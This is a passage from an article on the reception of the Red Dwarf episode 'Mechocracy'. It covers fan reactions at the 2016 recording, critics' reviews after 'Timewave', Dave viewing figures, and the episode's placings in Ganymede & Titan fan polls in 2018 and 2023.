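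"Meltdown" takes place on a planet of wax robots modelled on historical figures, where the heroes are at war with the villains. Rimmer takes command of the heroes, drills them mercilessly and wins, but nobody survives. The listener who had complained that "Mechocracy" neglects machine equality replied that the older episode has far more substance. It presents the people who want war as mad and willing to sacrifice anyone, and Lister tells Rimmer so.

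Another listener attributed the difference to the writing, saying that the older episodes explored a subject as part of a story, whereas the newer ones simply did the *Red Dwarf* version of it. Someone else traced the show's political satire back to 1989, reading "Timeslides" as an attack on the opportunism of Margaret Thatcher's Britain and "The Last Day" as an attack on its pension reforms. Other fans doubted this, and one asked whether it was a joke, but Grant and Naylor had written political comedy before, for *Spitting Image*.

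There is a strong case for calling "Mechocracy" a parody in its treatment of policy. Rimmer escapes its two most divisive subjects, migration when an advertisement interrupts him and abortion by agreeing with the questioner. The episode also makes its view of campaigning clear without a speech from Lister, who could hardly give one after talking Kryten into the smear campaign and promising to eat the toast.

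## How was the episode received?

The fans who watched the recording at Pinewood in February 2016 enjoyed "Mechocracy" but didn't think it was one of the greats. Six of them wrote about the evening for Ganymede & Titan. Stephen R. Fletcher found it great fun but "wouldn't call it one of the stand-out episodes", and he admitted that he would have had doubts about the plot if he had read it beforehand. Alisdair Green thought the second half felt a bit strange for *Red Dwarf* until the jokes won him over. Pete Martin predicted that the episode wouldn't reach the top 40 in the next fan ranking but would finish well above the bottom.

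Audience members gave cautious verdicts even though they greatly enjoyed the recording, which Fletcher had dreamed of attending since he was ten. Some had doubts about the opening, in which Kryten sits in silence and then tricks Rimmer into mopping. Fletcher found it slow at first, and Dan Pendleton reported that other spectators thought the first two scenes were unnecessary, although the scenes got huge laughs. Critics later counted them among the best in the episode.

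### Relief after "Timewave"

Critics saw "Mechocracy" a week after "Timewave", an episode about a ship where criticism is illegal. According to the press clippings in British Comedy Guide's *Chris Barrie*, Mark Harrison of Den of Geek called "Timewave" the worst episode since Dave revived the show, and Sophie Davies of CultBox called it "a confusing mess". Ian Wolf of On The Box thought it fitting that an episode about criticism had turned out badly. Ian Symes of Ganymede & Titan presented "Mechocracy" to fellow fans as a chance to "heal the pain" when it went online.

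Many reviewers began by expressing relief. Harrison, in Den of Geek, and Nick Joy, in Sci-Fi Bulletin, both greeted the episode with the words "this is more like it". Flickering Myth's reviewer, who writes as Villordsutch, felt some trepidation before watching but gave it eight out of ten. Wolf called it a return to form and was glad to see a much-loved character back. Davies wrote in CultBox that it was perhaps even a return to the form of the show's heyday in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

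Joy gave the episode nine out of ten and considered it the strongest of the series. Davies ranked it among the best of the Dave era, and Harrison thought it had a strong claim to be that era's first real classic. Harrison (2017) praised it again at the end of the series, writing in *UK TV review* for the website VODzilla that it "knocks it out of the park". Because both of these reviews are by the same critic, they shouldn't count as two separate favourable opinions.

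"Mechocracy" surely benefited from following "Timewave". In 2019, a listener commenting on Ganymede & Titan's DwarfCast 102 recalled feeling "rebound relief", as with "Trojan", the first episode of series X in 2012. But relief can't explain why, two years later, the same listener still called "Mechocracy" a favourite among the twelve episodes of series XI and XII, and had wanted to rewatch it more than any of the others.

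Fans also influenced one another, so the warm comments under Jonathan Capps's review for Ganymede & Titan are not entirely independent of it. One reader had felt lukewarm about "Mechocracy" until the site's enthusiasm improved their opinion. Another had loved "Timewave" at first but changed their mind after the site pointed out its faults.

### Four characters and a long silence

The critics mostly agreed that the episode worked because it put the four regulars back on their own ship. Joy concluded that the show didn't need big guest stars or technology. He enjoyed guessing how each character's flaws would make things worse, although he put the characters on the wrong teams, with the Cat and Lister against Rimmer and Kryten. Tessier was impressed that Naylor could still find new combinations of characters after so many episodes, such as Rimmer and the Cat, who are both thoroughly selfish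 but rarely work together.

Setting an episode aboard the ship doesn't guarantee a good reception. "Duct Soup" (1997) also confines the regular cast to a few rooms, and fans rank it near the bottom in polls. "Mechocracy" had better jokes, and many of those that critics singled out come before the strike.

Reviewers particularly liked Kryten's opening silence, during which Robert Llewellyn does nothing. Harrison put its length at thirty seconds and Tessier at two minutes, while Fletcher had counted almost a full minute in the studio. Capps wanted it to be longer, and would almost have given up the mopping joke to make room. It reminded him of stories about Norman Lovett, who played Holly and could get laughs in his stand-up act by standing on stage without speaking.

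Several reviewers also enjoyed Rimmer's love of a yellow alert, which he explains by saying that "someone's in danger, and it isn't you" (Tessier). They praised the exchange, left over from "Officer Rimmer", in which he promotes Lister so he can demote him. Capps thought it could have come from a deleted scene in the first series, and one of his readers called it one of the best scenes in the show's history.

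A few fans were less comfortable with Lister's portrayal in these scenes. One reader of Capps's review felt that the promotion joke briefly makes him look stupid, which suited the young Lister of 1988 better than the wiser one of recent series. Another could forgive him for downloading the virus while distracted by a game, but not for failing to recognise it after decades of fending for himself in space. Others replied that he does remember it from basic training and wasn't paying attention. That seems fair, since Lister has always been cleverer about things that interest him.

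### How much did the machines matter?

Few reviewers treated machine rights as the episode's main appeal. Joy's plot summary goes from the virus to "a political race" without mentioning a strike. Tessier covers the strike in a sentence that begins "Long story short". Villordsutch explains the machines' demands but then praises the four regular cast members. Davies enjoyed the parallels between the machines' worries and human politics, but mainly as a source of jokes.

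Harrison took the subject more seriously, asking in Den of Geek whether either candidate could deliver what the machines wanted. In his later review, he called their strike for equal rights and representation "an irresistible set-up". Capps was more interested in the machines as characters and admired the actors for making them somewhat eccentric but not cartoonish. He thought this mattered because the machines do so much in the story, and he called their part in removing the virus a "genius" touch.

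### The audience on Dave

About 1.1 million people watched "Mechocracy", compared with 1.3 million for "Timewave" and 1.4 million for "Cured", the first episode of the series. CultBox's *Red Dwarf XII proves ratings success* gives an official figure of 700,800 for "Cured", about half as many. The two counts must use different methods, and perhaps one includes repeats or later viewing, so the 1.1 million can only be compared with other figures from the same count. Even by the lower count, "Cured" was the most-watched scripted programme of its week outside the public service channels.

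The audience fell by 200,000 between "Timewave" and "Mechocracy", the largest drop between any two episodes of the series, and some viewers may have given up after "Timewave". But audiences for series XI had also shrunk as it went on, from 1.7 million to 1.2 million. "The ratings are great," Naylor told the Daily Express about a week after the broadcast, according to British Comedy Guide's *Red Dwarf*, and he expected everyone to want another series.

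### Too much old toast

The return of Talkie Toaster delighted most people, but its scene with Lister largely repeats the one in "White Hole". The studio audience noticed this at once. Martin normally begrudged the show reusing dialogue, but gave this scene a "free pass" because of the prop and the guest star. Capps called the scene a slightly extended rehash, but thought this barely mattered because David Ross's return improved the climax so much.

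Later listeners were less forgiving. Commenting on the 2021 commentary for Ganymede & Titan, one called the scene "just a rehash really", and another thought the toaster added nothing to the story. A listener to the 2019 podcast had suggested that instead of giving Lister another list of bread products, Naylor could have let him carry on to ridiculous lengths, naming anything even slightly related to bread.

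The toaster adds to the episode by casting the deciding vote. Davies defended its return because it fits so well into the plot. Lister's list reminded her of Monty Python's cheese shop sketch, in which a customer asks for one cheese after another and the shop has none of them. But the list has nothing to do with the election. A negotiation over a vote could have produced new jokes, and the old ones make it easy to compare the episode with "White Hole", which fans voted the sixth-best episode in 2018.

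The campaign films drew less criticism, even though they use many old clips. Davies found the clips relevant, and Tessier thought the episode referred to the past about as much as it could without spoiling the story. By 2021, some fans felt that the last three episodes of series XII had relied too heavily on nostalgia. Another fan replied that the show would draw complaints either way, because people had also complained when "Skipper", the final episode, sent Rimmer to other universes without mentioning his heroic double from "Dimension Jump" (1991). The discussion of "Mechocracy" then turned into a long argument about "Skipper", which amused one commenter.

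### Glasses and American sitcoms

The Cat's glasses divided the critics. Harrison found the blackmail "a bit arbitrary" but accepted it because it plays on the Cat's vanity. Tessier liked the glasses as one of the show's occasional references to its cast's age. Capps disliked the "cheap laughs" and said the subplot felt like an afterthought. He also regretted that Naylor let Kryten keep his victory but took away the Cat's new interest in reading, because keeping that interest would have better justified the glasses.

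One fan was reminded of an episode of the 1990s sitcom *Men Behaving Badly* in which a character called Tony needs glasses. In 2021, a listener suggested that the only glasses on the ship should have been hideous, and that Rimmer should have photographed the Cat wearing them. This would have kept the blackmail and given the Cat a reason for embarrassment that suited his character better.

Another complaint was that the story belonged in a different kind of comedy. A listener to the 2019 podcast could imagine it as a petty conflict between friends in *Friends* or *The Big Bang Theory*. The listener also compared it to "Krytie TV" (1999), one of the least popular *Red Dwarf* episodes. In 2021, a fan similarly called "Mechocracy" one of the least *Red Dwarf*-like episodes. Someone who partly agreed said it was still much better than "Krytie TV" because the characters at least behave like themselves.

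Other fans saw the ordinary plot as an advantage. A reader of Capps's review compared it to *The Munsters*, the 1960s American comedy about a family of monsters, which often put unsuitable characters into a standard sitcom story. Another listener in 2019 thought it resembled the show's early episodes, especially "Balance of Power" (1988), another story about who gets to give orders on a nearly empty ship, in which Lister tries to outrank Rimmer by passing an exam.

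That comparison answers the complaint well. *Red Dwarf* began as a comedy about two men who shared a room and couldn't stand each other, so petty conflict has been part of the show from the start. Harrison even praised Naylor for finding a new version of the crew's "usual petty power struggles". The stakes are also higher than in most flatshare comedies, since the crew are running out of oxygen when the campaign begins.

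### What the polls say

In February 2018, three months after the series ended, 313 fans ranked all 73 episodes for Ganymede & Titan's *The Pearl Poll Results* (2018). "Mechocracy" came 43rd, outside the top 40 but well clear of the bottom, as Martin had predicted two years earlier. One voter put it first and another put it last. The site's regular readers liked it more than other voters did and placed it in their top 36. This was an achievement because fans rarely rank later episodes among the first 36, which Grant and Naylor wrote together.

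Five years later, fans marked each episode out of ten for Ganymede & Titan's *The Coral Canvass Results* (2023). "Mechocracy" averaged 6.667 from 469 votes and fell to 49th of 74.

| Series XII episode | Viewers (millions) | Place in 2018 (of 73) | Place in 2023 (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cured" | 1.4 | 49 | 48 |
| "Siliconia" | 1.3 | 52 | 56 |
| "Timewave" | 1.3 | 70 | 74 |
| "Mechocracy" | 1.1 | 43 | 49 |
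| "M-Corp" | 1.0 | 38 | 46 |
| "Skipper" | 1.0 | 31 | 32 or higher |

The three episodes with the smallest audiences did best in 2018. By 2023, "Cured" had moved slightly ahead of "Mechocracy", which surprised the site because fans generally considered the second half of the series the best run of the Dave era. The site blamed what it calls second-survey syndrome, the tendency of an episode to slip once it is no longer new.

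The fall looks worse than it was. *The Promised Land*, which didn't exist in 2018, took one of the places above "Mechocracy". Five older episodes also overtook it, but less than 0.2 of a mark separated it from "Officer Rimmer" in 44th place. More than half of the voters in 2018 were regular readers of the site, but in 2023 only 187 of 692 participants said they were, and many didn't answer. The regulars had been keener on "Mechocracy" than other voters, so a broader electorate could have lowered its position without anybody changing their mind.

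An average of 6.667 is also less impressive than it sounds. A fan on Ganymede & Titan compared the poll with the star ratings in Tom Salinsky's book *Red Dwarf: Discovering the TV Series* (2024) and pointed out that averages from hundreds of people use only about half of the scale. Even "Timewave", in last place, averaged 4.323.

The site's commentary on the 2023 result still found plenty to enjoy in the campaign films and the debate. It described the satire as hardly on the level of *The Thick of It*, the BBC comedy about British government, a comparison Tessier had also made in 2017. It called Talkie Toaster the episode's other selling point and did not mention the strike.
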